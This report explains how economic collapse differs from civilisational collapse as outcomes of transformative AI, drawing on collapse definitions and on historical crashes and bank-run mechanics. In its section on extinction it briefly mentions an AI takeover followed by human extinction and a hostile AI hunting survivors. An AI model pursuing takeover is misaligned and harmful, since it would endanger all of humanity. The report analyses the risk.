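# Economic collapse and civilisational collapse as outcomes of transformative AI: how they differ and how to prepare for each

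## What do economic collapse and civilisational collapse mean?

People fear that rapid progress in artificial intelligence could cause economic collapse or civilisational collapse. In an economic collapse, the value of assets, output or money falls sharply and stays low, though the basic order of society may hold. In a civilisational collapse, the state, the law and the supply of essentials break down for a long time across a large region or the whole world. Either can happen without the other, and preparations for one can be nearly useless in the other.

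Suppose someone earns $4,000 a month and has $200,000 of savings in shares. If share prices fall by 80%, the savings shrink to $40,000 and the person has to delay retirement by years, perhaps forever. But the employer still pays their salary each month, the supermarket still has food, and a landlord who changes the locks can still be taken to court. Now suppose share prices hold, but the taps run dry and no shop within reach can take a card. The person still has $200,000 in shares but can't use it to buy a bottle of water.

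### Claims, and the things behind them

So much survives the fall in share prices because a financial asset is only a claim on someone else's future payments. A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, often a government, promises to pay interest and return the sum on a set date. A bank deposit is a customer's loan to the bank, which promises to repay it on demand. A person's wealth is the value of these claims and everything else they own, minus their debts, at one moment. Income is what they receive over a month or a year. A crash reduces wealth at once, but it reduces income only if employers cut jobs or pay, or if companies and borrowers stop paying investors.

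Share prices depend on expectations about the future, so they can change a lot while nothing physical changes. The simplest textbook formula is price = D / (r − g), where D is next year's dividend (the cash a company pays its owners), r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With a dividend of $4, a demanded return of 6% and growth of 2%, the share is worth $100. If investors come to demand 10% and expect dividends to shrink by 10% a year, it is worth $20, an 80% loss, though the company has the same machines and staff as the day before. Bond prices also fall when investors demand higher returns. A promise of $100 in a year's time sells for about $95 when investors want 5%, and for $80 when they want 25%. If the borrower never pays, the lender loses a claim and the borrower sheds a debt, but the farm or power station that the loan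 paid for is still standing. Whether anyone can still afford to run it depends on banks, suppliers and governments.

Inflation is a general rise in prices, which reduces what a fixed payment will buy. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a deposit that pays 3% when people expect 8% inflation has a real rate of −5%. Hyperinflation is usually defined as price rises of at least 50% a month. At that rate, prices multiply by about 130 in a year, and a deposit of $10,000 buys what $77 bought before.

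Governments and central banks can make such losses larger or smaller. A government that fails to pay its debt on the agreed terms is in sovereign default. Under fiscal dominance, the central bank has to keep the government solvent even if that causes inflation. Lenders may then get all their money back, but in a currency that buys much less. A central bank can also act as lender of last resort, lending to solvent institutions when nobody else will. That can stop a bank run before depositors lose anything.

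Civilisational collapse, by contrast, concerns essential services and state capacity. Essential services are food, water, power, health care, payments, communications and policing. State capacity is a government's ability to raise taxes, enforce law and deliver services. Payments are hard to assign to one kind of collapse, because card networks are infrastructure that exists to move financial claims.

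### Transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The idea comes from a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) quote it in *The Economics of p(doom)* alongside their own stricter definition, which requires that unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than humans. AI could meet the first definition without meeting the second, by upending whole industries while remaining worse than people at many jobs. The first is the relevant one for anyone worried about savings or the water supply, because it is based on AI's effects.

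In March 2025 Growiec and Prettner saw no sign of an economic transition on that scale. They counted OpenAI's o3 among the nearest candidates for human-level general AI, partly for its progress on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. AI systems have since become far more capable. By December 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. More than a billion people use it. Methods for making these systems reliably do what their developers intend are still imperfect. Output and daily life have not yet changed as much as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

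### What has to fall before it counts as a collapse

The best-known definition of collapse comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which says that a society collapses when it rapidly loses a significant part of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity here includes specialised work, social ranks, central control, trade and the size of the territory under one government. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or building towards it, for more than one or two generations, so the end of the short-lived Carolingian Empire does not count as a collapse. "Rapidly" means within a few decades, and a slower or less severe loss counts as decline.

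For Tainter, collapse is a political process that may have economic consequences. A stock market crash is therefore not a collapse unless political structures fail too. But economics helps explain why societies collapse. As the writer Matthew Butterick summarises the theory in *The collapse of complex societies*, each added layer of complexity requires more resources and returns less, until the society has too little in reserve when a war or another shock arrives.

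*What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* (Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo) argues that definitions of this kind leave out what is bad about collapse. The break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a huge loss of hierarchy and central control, yet most people would celebrate it. The paper proposes instead that a society has collapsed when it has lost the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. A more formal paper, *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023), adds that the loss must be hard to reverse and must be a loss of capacity. A society has therefore not collapsed if a more competent government could restore supplies with the means at hand.

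The end of the classic Maya period shows why the choice of definition matters. Scholars agree that the class of divine kings largely disappeared. This is strong evidence of collapse if the term means a loss of complexity, but if it means a failure to meet people's needs, we also have to know whether the missing population died of hunger, disease and war or moved somewhere better. The two definitions are closer than they look, though. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Collapse* quotes another line from Tainter, in which the structure that provides services to the population weakens or disappears.

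The needs-based test is better for someone who wants to know whether they will still have running water. It is not enough by itself, because mass starvation can also happen under a strong state. The famine of China's Great Leap Forward killed millions, yet the government stayed in power. The definition of civilisational collapse therefore has to include the failure of the state and the law as well as of supplies.

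Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) distinguishes societal collapse from narrower kinds of collapse. Kemp describes power as control over decisions, resources, violence and information, amplified by the size and health of the population. A state collapses when its government falls apart, an economy collapses when it breaks down, as in the Great Depression, and a population collapses when a large number of people die. Kemp uses "societal collapse" only when all of these systems crumble together, fairly quickly and for a long time. The book's glossary, as quoted in a Peace Magazine article also titled *Goliath's Curse*, lists the resulting losses as hierarchy, population density and energy capture.

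According to Kemp's figures, the average state has lasted 326 years, and most states that ended did so without societal collapse. The effects of collapse also vary within a single empire. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen currency and large towns disappear within her lifetime, while an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little more than a change in who collected the taxes.

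Researchers who study worldwide catastrophes use a much stricter definition. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez reserves the term civilisational collapse for an event in which nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government) produce little or nothing at the same time, for more than six months. The fall of Rome does not come close to meeting this definition. Rodriguez also considers whether civilisation would collapse if the world economy did, leaving currencies worthless and ending international trade. She thinks it might, since most industries depend on goods from abroad, but that this is not obvious.

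*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a rapid and enduring loss of capital and of the system's identity. Collapse can raise mortality, but the definition doesn't require a particular number of deaths. The paper uses separate terms for disasters that disrupt critical systems and also kill 10% or 25% of humanity, and describes these thresholds as partly arbitrary.

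### How the two outcomes get merged

Much of the confusion between economic and civilisational collapse comes from definitions that join their criteria with "or". The entry *Civilizational collapse* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term as a drastic and extended decrease in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the entire world. Read literally, this includes a worldwide depression that drastically reduced trade and specialised work, even if water supplies never failed. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) list economic collapse among the possible global catastrophes, and count a disaster as global if it kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion. If paper losses count, a large enough fall in share prices would meet the $10 trillion threshold without killing anyone.

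In *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, the ecologists Cumming and Peterson (2017) criticise economists for using "collapse" loosely and often with exaggeration. Yet their own examples of loss include both the 2008 trade slump, when imports and exports fell by over 10% in more than 90% of rich OECD countries, and the loss of more than 90% of the lowland Maya population.

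Some writing on AI risk counts hyperinflation as a form of civilisational collapse, alongside civil war and a steep drop in life expectancy. Germany in 1923 would then qualify, although the republic survived. Grouping these outcomes together can lead people to prepare for the wrong one. If hyperinflation has a 20% chance of happening and civil war or mass death has a 2% chance, a forecaster might add these up and report a 22% chance of "collapse". A reader who responded by buying water filters would be prepared for only about a tenth of that risk, because the rest is a risk to their savings.

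### Thresholds

Cumming and Peterson use four criteria for collapse. The first is that the system loses its identity, which requires agreeing on what would have to disappear for it to stop being the same system. They argue that this choice is subjective but need not be arbitrary. The loss must also happen fast (for human societies, typically within 25 years), be substantial, and last longer than a generation. Detroit, one of their own examples, lost 60% of its people over some 60 years, which the speed criterion would class as a decline rather than a collapse.

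In an economic collapse, financial claims and the production they finance fail. This report uses the term when even one country's shares, government bonds or money lose at least two-thirds of their value after inflation, or its output falls by at least a tenth. The value or output must also still be below its old level five years after the fall began. A drop that reverses sooner is a crash or a recession.

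In a civilisational collapse, most people in the affected area cannot reliably get food, water and physical protection, and no state there can restore these or enforce the law. These conditions must affect at least one in fifty of the people alive at the time, about 165 million today, and last for more than a year. The threshold is a share of humanity because a fixed threshold of 165 million would exclude the collapse of the Roman Empire, which held only 60 to 70 million people at its height. The minimum duration is one year rather than a generation because households and governments cannot wait 25 years to find out which event they are living through. Smaller or shorter failures are classed as breakdowns of order, which are far more common and can be just as deadly for the people caught in them.

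All these numbers are judgements, and a loss of 67% is not meaningfully different from one of 65%. But a forecaster who uses them has to say what is falling, how far and for how long.

### Orlov's five stages

An early attempt to pull the layers apart came from the writer Dmitry Orlov (2008), in *The Five Stages of Collapse*, during the American mortgage crisis. Each stage begins when people lose a particular kind of trust:

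- **Financial.** People stop believing that the future will resemble the past closely enough for anyone to price risk. Banks become insolvent and savings vanish.
- **Commercial.** People stop believing that the market will provide. Money loses its value or becomes scarce, hoarding begins, and shops run short of necessities.
- **Political.** Official relief fails, and people no longer expect the government to take care of them.
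- **Social.** Charities and local groups run out of resources or fall into conflict.
- **Cultural.** People lose faith in human kindness itself, and families split up to compete for food.

The first stage is an economic collapse, and social order has plainly broken down by the fourth. Economic collapse turns into civilisational collapse at the commercial stage, because necessities run short while there is still a government that might relieve the shortages.

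Orlov insists that no mechanism automatically takes a society to complete collapse, and gives the Soviet Union as an example. Most of its economy shut down for a time, but the army, public utilities and public transport kept working, and most people kept their housing and access to food. Orlov attributes this to the command economy, which had tied daily necessities to physical supplies instead of markets. If that is right, how far a financial collapse spreads depends on how people get food and heating when money stops working.

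Orlov's scheme has weaknesses. He denies that one stage automatically leads to the next, yet in the same essay he calls cascading failure the default. He also predicted that American lending to insolvent banks would eventually cause hyperinflation and cut off imports, but the lending went ahead and the hyperinflation never came. He thought resisting the first two stages was a waste of effort, whereas New Society Publishers' blurb for his later book, *The Five Stages of Collapse*, suggests that a good response to the first three may prevent the last two. The biggest problem for the present subject is that every sequence begins with finance, so the scheme can't describe a situation in which people's shares hold their value but they have no running water.

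### Extinction, and four combinations

Human extinction is a third outcome, because nobody would be left to recover or to use savings or stored water. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that there would be no chance to learn from experience, so only prevention helps. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of even 99% of people now alive, because all future generations would be lost. Both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers count as existential risks, as the review *Extinction of the human species* explains.

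Collapse is also far from extinction in terms of population. Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors worldwide falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. In one of her calculations, 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics but not for a hostile AI that searches for survivors. Growiec and Prettner model extinction that follows an AI takeover either immediately or after a delay. In the immediate case, extinction could happen while share prices are still high and shops are still full.

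We can classify outcomes short of extinction by whether asset values fall and whether social order holds. In the table, "breaks" includes breakdowns of order that are too small or too short to count as civilisational collapse.

| | Social order holds | Social order breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Asset values hold** | Canada in the mid-1990s | New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005: water, power and policing failed in the city while US share prices held up |
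| **Asset values fall** | The United States in the Great Depression | Russia, 1917–1921: the new government repudiated the state's bonds and the rouble lost nearly all its value, amid civil war and famine |

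## How often has a financial crash been followed by a breakdown of social order?

Financial crashes have often led to protests and changes of government, and occasionally to riots that killed hundreds of people. No crash since 1870 has by itself led to civilisational collapse. Where law and essential services failed across a large area, war or state failure usually came before the financial losses.

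In four of the best-known cases, people lost a great deal while most of the social order survived. The table's output figures for the United States and Argentina come from *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008), which measures each fall in output per person from the peak year to the lowest one. All four cases meet the thresholds for economic collapse set out above.

| | Financial losses | Fall in output | Government |
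|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 1929–33** | Leading shares lost 89% of their price | 29% | Elections took place on schedule |
| **Iceland, 2008–10** | Shares lost over 90%, and the króna about half its value against the euro | About 10% | The cabinet resigned and an early election followed |
| **Argentina, 1998–2002** | The state froze deposits and defaulted, and the peso lost about 70% against the dollar | 22% | Five presidents held office within two weeks |
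| **Russia, 1989–98** | Savings lost nearly all their value in 1992, and the state defaulted in 1998 | About 40% | The Soviet state ended in 1991 |

### The United States in the Great Depression

By early 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and some 9,000 banks had failed in three years. In March every bank in the country closed for about a week. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) found that life expectancy nevertheless rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 at the bottom of the slump, with gains for men and women and for white and non-white Americans.

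Part of that gain comes from the choice of starting year. Influenza was unusually deadly in the winter of 1928–29, and life expectancy had already been about 60 in 1927. But Tapia Granados and Diez Roux found that throughout the period from 1920 to 1940, deaths tended to peak in boom years such as 1923, 1926 and 1929, and fell in the recessions of 1921, 1930–33 and 1938. One likely reason is that people drive and work less in a slump, so fewer die in accidents. Suicides rose in the Depression, but they made up less than 2% of deaths.

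The US murder rate climbed from about 8 per 100,000 people in 1929 to nearly 10 in 1933, then fell for the rest of the decade although unemployment stayed high. Farmers grew more food than they could sell, and farm prices dropped by more than half. People went hungry because they had no income to buy food. In July 1932 the army drove protesting war veterans out of their camp in Washington, which was about as close as the federal government came to fighting its own citizens. President Hoover lost the election that November and handed over power in March, as the law required.

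### The crisis of 2008

In the United States, share prices fell by 57% between 2007 and 2009 and output fell by about 4%, but violent crime went down. This was a crash rather than an economic collapse in this report's terms, since share prices recovered within six years.

Iceland's three largest banks, whose assets were around nine times the country's yearly output, all failed within about a week in October 2008. The government moved their domestic business into new banks, so people could still use their deposits and cards. It also restricted moving money out of the country and borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in trouble. Crowds banged pots and pans outside parliament that winter, and the police used tear gas for the first time since 1949. The cabinet resigned in January 2009. Shops stayed open throughout, and by about 2015 output had passed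 its old peak.

Greece had the longest slump, losing about a quarter of its output between 2008 and 2013. MoneyWeek's *The causes of unrest* reported that violent crime there nearly doubled between 2007 and 2009, and that suicides in the first half of 2011 were 40% higher than a year earlier. Both figures are hard to interpret, because the crime figures stop before most of the slump and the suicide rate started out as one of the lowest in Europe. The Greek state cut pensions and defaulted on its bonds in 2012, but it kept paying pensions and holding elections.

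In Spain, death rates fell faster once the crisis began. *Business cycle and mortality in Spain* describes work by Regidor and colleagues, who used census records to follow people at different levels of wealth until 2011. Deaths fell more in 2008–11 than in 2004–07 in every group except the wealthiest women. The data cover only the first four years of the crisis, so they can't rule out harm that takes longer to appear.

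### Argentina in 2001–02

Argentina's slump began in 1998, when the law still fixed the peso at one US dollar. By late 2001 depositors were pulling their money out of the banks, and on 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. The limit also hurt people who had no savings, because many poorer Argentines worked off the books and their employers could no longer get the cash to pay them.

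Looting spread within three weeks. Nearly 40 people died in the unrest of December 2001, many of them killed by police, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned and left the palace by helicopter. By 2 January, Argentina had its fifth president, counting de la Rúa and two caretakers, and had announced what was then the largest sovereign default in history.

In 2002 more than a fifth of workers in Argentina were unemployed and over half the population lived in poverty. Perhaps 2.5 million people joined barter clubs, where members traded food, clothes and haircuts for printed credits. The credits lost their value because organisers printed too many and forgers added more, and most of the clubs had closed by the end of the year.

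The crash had a small effect on deaths in Argentina. Infant mortality rose from 16.3 to 16.8 per 1,000 births in 2002 before it began falling again, and the murder rate peaked at about 9 per 100,000. The country grew far more food than its people could eat, though some children in poor provinces still died of malnutrition. The government paid a small monthly benefit to about two million unemployed heads of household. Output grew by 8% or 9% a year from 2003 and passed its 1998 peak by 2005.

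### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet state began to fail before the country's financial collapse, and in 1989 it had no stock market. Central planners lost control of the factories, the republics held back taxes, and shops emptied because official prices were too low. After a failed coup in August 1991, the union dissolved in December. Russia freed most prices the following month, and they rose about 26-fold over 1992, which destroyed most people's savings.

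Russia's death toll was by far the worst of the four cases. Male life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1989 to under 58 in 1994, and the murder rate more than doubled, to over 30 per 100,000. Between 1992 and 2001, roughly 2.5 to 3 million more adults died than would have at earlier death rates. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Drinking explains a large part of the increase. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had kept heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s, so some of the later deaths had only been postponed. Job losses and worsening hospitals probably account for some of the rest.

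There was no famine when the Soviet Union collapsed. Families grew much of their own food on small plots, and public utilities kept working, as Orlov pointed out. But wars broke out in Tajikistan, Georgia, Moldova and Chechnya, and between Armenians and Azerbaijanis, and in October 1993 President Yeltsin's tanks shelled the Russian parliament. The Soviet Union had about 290 million people, so a failure across the whole country would easily have met this report's size threshold for civilisational collapse. The Soviet case does not count as one because most people could still get food and water, and the new states took over the police, courts and pensions almost at once.

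Russia's financial crash came in August 1998, when the government defaulted and let the rouble fall. Russian shares had already lost most of their value, and their twelve-month fall eventually passed 90%. Many banks failed, but output was growing again within months and no part of the state collapsed. Male life expectancy dropped by about two years between 1998 and 2000, so the crash may have caused deaths. Even so, Russians suffered much more from the end of the Soviet state in 1991 than from the 1998 crash.

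### Two crashes that led to deadly disorder

Albania in 1997 is the clearest case of a financial crash that broke social order. Pyramid schemes had promised impossible returns and paid older depositors with newer depositors' money. When the schemes failed, they owed about half of the country's yearly output, and most families had money in them. Crowds looted the army's weapons depots, the government lost control of the south, and about 2,000 people died. An Italian-led military force arrived in April, and an election followed in June. Output fell by about a tenth that year, but the economy was growing again the next year.

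Indonesia's rupiah lost more than 80% of its dollar value between mid-1997 and mid-1998, and the country's output fell by 13% in 1998. Riots in May 1998 killed over 1,000 people, and mobs targeted the ethnic Chinese minority. President Suharto resigned that month after three decades in power. The army and the civil service stayed in place and the country held free elections in 1999, though fighting continued for years in some outlying provinces.

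Output fell less in both cases than in the American Depression, so the depth of a slump is by itself a poor predictor of whether people will riot.

### How often a crash leads to a depression

Selected cases can support almost any conclusion, so a full count is better evidence. Barro and Ursúa looked for every fall of at least 10% in consumer spending or output per person since 1870. They found 95 such falls in spending across 24 countries and 152 in output across 36. A country had about a 3.5% chance of entering one in any given year, or about one every 29 years. The average fall was 21–22% and took three and a half years.

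The worst economic disasters came with war. Barro and Ursúa matched 112 falls in spending with falls in output. In the 31 cases where the country was fighting a war, spending fell by 32% on average and output by 27%. In the other 81, the average falls were 15% and 13%. Germany's output per person fell by 28% in the Depression and by 74% at the end of the Second World War.

In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, the same two economists then asked how often a stock market crash comes with a depression. They defined a crash as a loss of at least 25% after inflation, possibly spread over several years, and a depression as a fall of at least 10% in output or spending. Thirty countries had 232 crashes and 100 depressions up to 2006, and the two coincided in 71 cases. War accounted for 41% of those cases. A peacetime crash had a 22% chance of coming with a depression and a 3% chance of coming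 with a major one, defined as a fall of at least 25%. The journal version, Barro and Ursúa's *Stock-market crashes and depressions* (2017), gives 31% and 10%. These higher figures match a count that includes wartime crashes, since 71 is 31% of 232.

Even the peacetime figure may be too high for a rich country today. When Barro wrote in a newspaper in 2009 that the United States faced about a 20% chance of depression, The New Republic's *Sizing Up The Odds Of A Depression* objected that he had grouped postwar rich countries with all the other cases. Barro and Ursúa's data support the objection, showing only nine falls in consumer spending of 10% or more in rich OECD countries between the end of the Second World War and 2006, four of them in Iceland. But Greece and Iceland both had such slumps soon after the data end.

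Many of the losses were also temporary. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) estimated that countries later regain about half of the lost spending. Barro and Ursúa counted 95 spending disasters, but only 43 when they counted falls in the underlying trend, which filters out short slumps.

To turn these figures into a probability that order breaks down, we have to guess how often a depression leads to a breakdown. Suppose one in five major depressions and one in fifty smaller ones do. The chance of a breakdown after a peacetime crash is then 3% × 1/5 + 19% × 1/50, or about 1%. Only the 3% and 19% come from history, and someone who thinks Albania is typical would guess much higher fractions than 1/5 and 1/50.

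### Votes, riots and strikes

Crashes have more regular effects on politics. In *Going to Extremes* (2015), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch collected the results of 827 elections in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014, and the dates of 103 systemic banking crises. For each of the five years after an economic peak, they estimated how far votes had shifted, and compared recessions with and without a banking crisis. They controlled for growth, inflation and permanent differences between countries.

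Far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% within five years of a crisis. In simple averages, their share rose from about 6% to about 10%. The far left made no measurable gains. After crises since the Second World War, governing parties have lost about 4 percentage points and parliaments have gained roughly one party. The number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations more than doubled, from about 1.2 a year to just under 3. After 1950, though, the increase came from strikes and demonstrations, with no significant rise in violent riots.

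The "far right" in this study includes populist parties that compete in ordinary elections, such as the UK Independence Party. A larger vote for them is a political change that can happen while a country's courts and water supply keep working.

The effects also faded, with almost all of the measures back to their old levels ten years after a crisis. *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*, a later article by the same researchers in History News Network, is more pessimistic about the years after 2008. That crisis may have been an exception, since it hit so many countries at once.

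Funke and colleagues conclude that banking crises do more political damage than other slumps, even equally deep ones. By the fifth year, the far right had gained 33% after banking crises and under 8% after ordinary recessions. The evidence for a difference between banking crises and equally deep slumps is weaker. That difference is statistically significant for the first four years but not the fifth, and it is never significant for the years between the world wars. The researchers suggest that voters blame politicians for banking crises and resent the bailouts, whereas they may excuse a slump that follows an oil shock or a natural disaster.

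Government policy after the crash also seems to matter. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They measured unrest by counting the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted coups that the New York Times reported in each country and year. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose as a share of output, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3% of output, and about 4 when it fell by 5% or more. Tax rises had little or no effect.

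Spending cuts mattered more than the slump. In a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, deepening the government's spending cuts from 1% to 10% of output raises the predicted number of incidents from about 0.1 to 0.7 a year. If the cuts stay at 1% and the economy shrinks by 10% instead, the number rises only to about 0.3.

Governments tend to cut spending when things are already going badly, so the cuts might not be the cause of the unrest. Governments also copy their neighbours, so Ponticelli and Voth isolated the part of each country's cuts that could be predicted from its neighbours' cuts the year before. On this measure, a cut of 2.5% of output was associated with 1.7 extra incidents per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the simpler analysis. A tenfold jump is a reason for caution, particularly as neighbours' policies predict a country's own cuts only moderately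 well. But the basic link between cuts and unrest also appears outside Europe, in a separate set of protest data that runs to 2014.

Almost all of this unrest was far milder than a breakdown of order. The result came mainly from strikes, riots and demonstrations, and little from coups and assassinations. The highest count in the dataset is 38 incidents, in Italy in 1947, and the Italian republic survived.

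### Why the record could mislead in either direction

A simple correlation between economic disasters and social breakdown would overstate how dangerous crashes are, because in some cases the economic loss is mostly a result of the breakdown. War destroys factories, ruins currencies and kills people, and the failure of a state can do the same, as in the Soviet Union. Preventing a stock market crash beforehand would have changed little in these cases.

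Gaps in the data could have the opposite effect, because collapsing countries rarely compile statistics. Barro and Ursúa left out Malaysia and Singapore, whose records stop during the Second World War, and Turkey, whose records start only after the Ottoman Empire had ended. They also left out Russia, because its data weren't ready. Funke and colleagues studied 20 countries that are rich today, which excludes any country that never recovered from a crash.

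The sample is also smaller than it looks, because many of the 103 banking crises came in waves, as in 1907, 1931 and 2008, and so were not independent. Outside wartime, none of them led to a breakdown of the state and of basic supplies that lasted more than a year. If the crises were independent and each carried a 3% risk, the chance of seeing no such breakdown would be only about 4% (0.97 to the power of 103). But if they amount to only 20 independent tests, that chance would be about 5% even with a 14% risk per crisis.

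These numbers may also be a less reliable guide to a crash caused by AI, because every recovery described here involved employers hiring people again. If AI could do the work of the people who lost their jobs, employers might not rehire, and the political effects might not fade within ten years.

### Germany after 1930

Excluding the wartime cases creates a problem, because a depression might help to cause a war. Germany is the case that worries people most. Its output per person fell by 28% up to 1932, a major bank failed in July 1931, and about six million people were out of work. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, over 30% in both elections of 1932 and over 40% in March 1933. By 1945 much of Europe was in ruins. If the Depression put Hitler in power, it contributed to the worst disasters in Barro and Ursúa's data, which they attribute to war.

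Local evidence supports the link. Economists who compared German cities found that the Nazi vote grew more where firms had depended on Danatbank, which failed in 1931. Others found that it grew more in districts where Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's spending cuts and tax rises did the most damage. Both comparisons are within one country, so neither Germany's defeat in 1918 nor its constitution can explain the differences.

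But the Depression can't have been enough on its own to end democracy. Output per person fell by 29% in the United States and by 35% in Canada, and both remained democracies. Chile's output fell by 36%, and it went through a naval mutiny and several governments in 1931–32 before returning to constitutional rule. Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922, before the Depression. Funke and colleagues found that the interwar rise of political extremes came partly from just two of their 20 countries, Germany and Italy.

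The timing also complicates the link between the Depression and Hitler's rise to power. The Nazis lost votes between July and November 1932, and the economy was near its lowest point or already past it when conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor in January 1933. Those politicians could have chosen otherwise. Unemployed workers were more likely to turn to the Communists than to the Nazis, who did best among Protestants in the countryside and small towns.

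The Depression probably made a Nazi government possible, but other conditions were needed to bring it about. In the work on interwar elections that Funke and colleagues extend, De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke found that hard times helped the far right most in countries where democracy was young, extremist parties already had a foothold and governments let the slump continue. If so, a crash could lead to catastrophe many years later, even after share prices had recovered.

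### What separates mild cases from severe ones

The clearest difference is whether the state keeps working. Iceland's banks failed more completely than America's did in the 1930s, but the government could still pay its staff, keep the payment system running and borrow abroad. In Russia in 1992 the tax system, currency and borders were all changing at once, and in Albania the soldiers guarding the weapons depots left.

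Who bears the losses also matters. At most about one American household in ten owned shares in 1929, so the fall in share prices did less direct harm to most families than the later bank failures and job losses. In contrast, most Albanian families had money in the pyramid schemes, and Argentina's limit on withdrawals kept poor people from getting cash they needed that week. By this measure, rich countries have become more exposed to a fall in share prices, since more than half of American households now own shares, mostly through pension accounts.

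Supplies of food and heating kept deaths down even where the financial system failed. The United States and Argentina both produced more food than they needed, and Russians had vegetable plots. A country that imports most of its food and loses the ability to pay for it would be in much more danger. Iceland imported a great deal, but it had only about 300,000 people to feed, a large fishing fleet and foreign lenders willing to help.

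The official response to a crash can cause a depression or prevent one. *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction* (Brunnermeier and Landau, 2026) argues that the damage depends less on the initial shock than on what governments do next. In 2008 the major economies coordinated their rescues, and central banks lent one another currency through swap lines. Between the wars, countries had answered one another's tariffs and devaluations with their own. Central banks in 2008 could also learn from the 1930s, so some of the improvement may be permanent.

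Governments may now be less able to respond to a financial crash. Brunnermeier and Landau think governments would find it harder to cooperate, because tariffs have become normal again and swap lines could become a political bargaining tool. Governments also have less room to borrow. Public debt in OECD countries stood at 112% of yearly output at the end of 2024, nearly 40 percentage points higher than in 2007. A government that can't borrow in a crisis may have to cut spending, which is the response Ponticelli and Voth associate most strongly with unrest.

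## By what steps could a financial crash cut off food, power and public services?

A financial crash can cut off food and power only by stopping payments, because suppliers who don't expect to be paid stop supplying. Several things have to go wrong before a fall in share prices empties supermarkets, and in past crises governments and central banks have usually stepped in early enough to prevent the worst of these failures.

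### From falling prices to failing banks

The trouble starts with borrowed money. Investors often pledge assets as collateral, which the lender can take if they don't repay. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares and owes $80, and its lender limits the loan to 80% of the shares' value. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund has $90 of shares and still owes $80. To get back to 80%, it has to sell $40 of shares, almost half of what it holds, and use the money to repay part of the loan. When many funds do this at once, prices fall further and force more sales.

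Losses on this scale make depositors worry about their banks, and a bank can fail even if its loans are good. For example, a bank with $100 in deposits might hold $10 in cash and loans that will bring in $95 if it waits for borrowers to repay. If it has to sell the loans at once to repay depositors, it gets only $60 for them, which leaves it $30 short of what it owes.

| | Depositors wait | Everyone withdraws at once |
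|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 | $10 |
| Value of loans | $95 | $60 |
| Available to repay $100 of deposits | $105 | $70 |

If everyone withdraws, the first $70 of claims are paid in full and the last $30 get nothing. Once its cash is gone, the bank uses up about $1.58 of loans for every dollar it raises, so if withdrawals pass about $19, too little remains to repay those who waited. A depositor who expects others to withdraw a fifth of the money should therefore withdraw too, even if they know the loans are sound.

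Depositors who believe a government guarantee have no reason to run. They wait, the loans bring in $95, and the guarantee costs nothing. Alternatively, a central bank can lend the bank $90 against its loans, so that the bank can pay out all $100 and repay the central bank as its borrowers repay. But both remedies depend on the loans being good. If the crash has cut what borrowers will ever repay to $70, the bank has only $80 to cover $100 of deposits, and somebody has to lose $20.

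Bank runs now happen faster than they used to. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. Many were young companies that needed the money for wages. The US authorities closed the bank the next morning and guaranteed all its deposits that weekend. Customers could get their money on Monday.

### From failing banks to empty shelves

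Most people and companies also use bank deposits to make payments. If a bank shuts and nobody takes over its accounts, its customers can't pay wages or suppliers, however large their balances.

Next, suppliers stop offering trade credit. They usually deliver goods first and wait a month or more for the money, but if they doubt that a customer can pay, they ask for cash in advance, when the customer has the least of it. Exporters who don't know a buyer often rely on a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once documents show that the goods have been shipped. An exporter who doesn't trust the bank leaves the goods in port.

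Shops then sell what they have but can't reorder. Fresh food runs out within days, while tinned food and spare parts last longer. The government also collects less tax, and if nobody will lend to it, it may be unable to pay police officers, nurses and water engineers. Many would keep working without pay for a while, but probably not for months.

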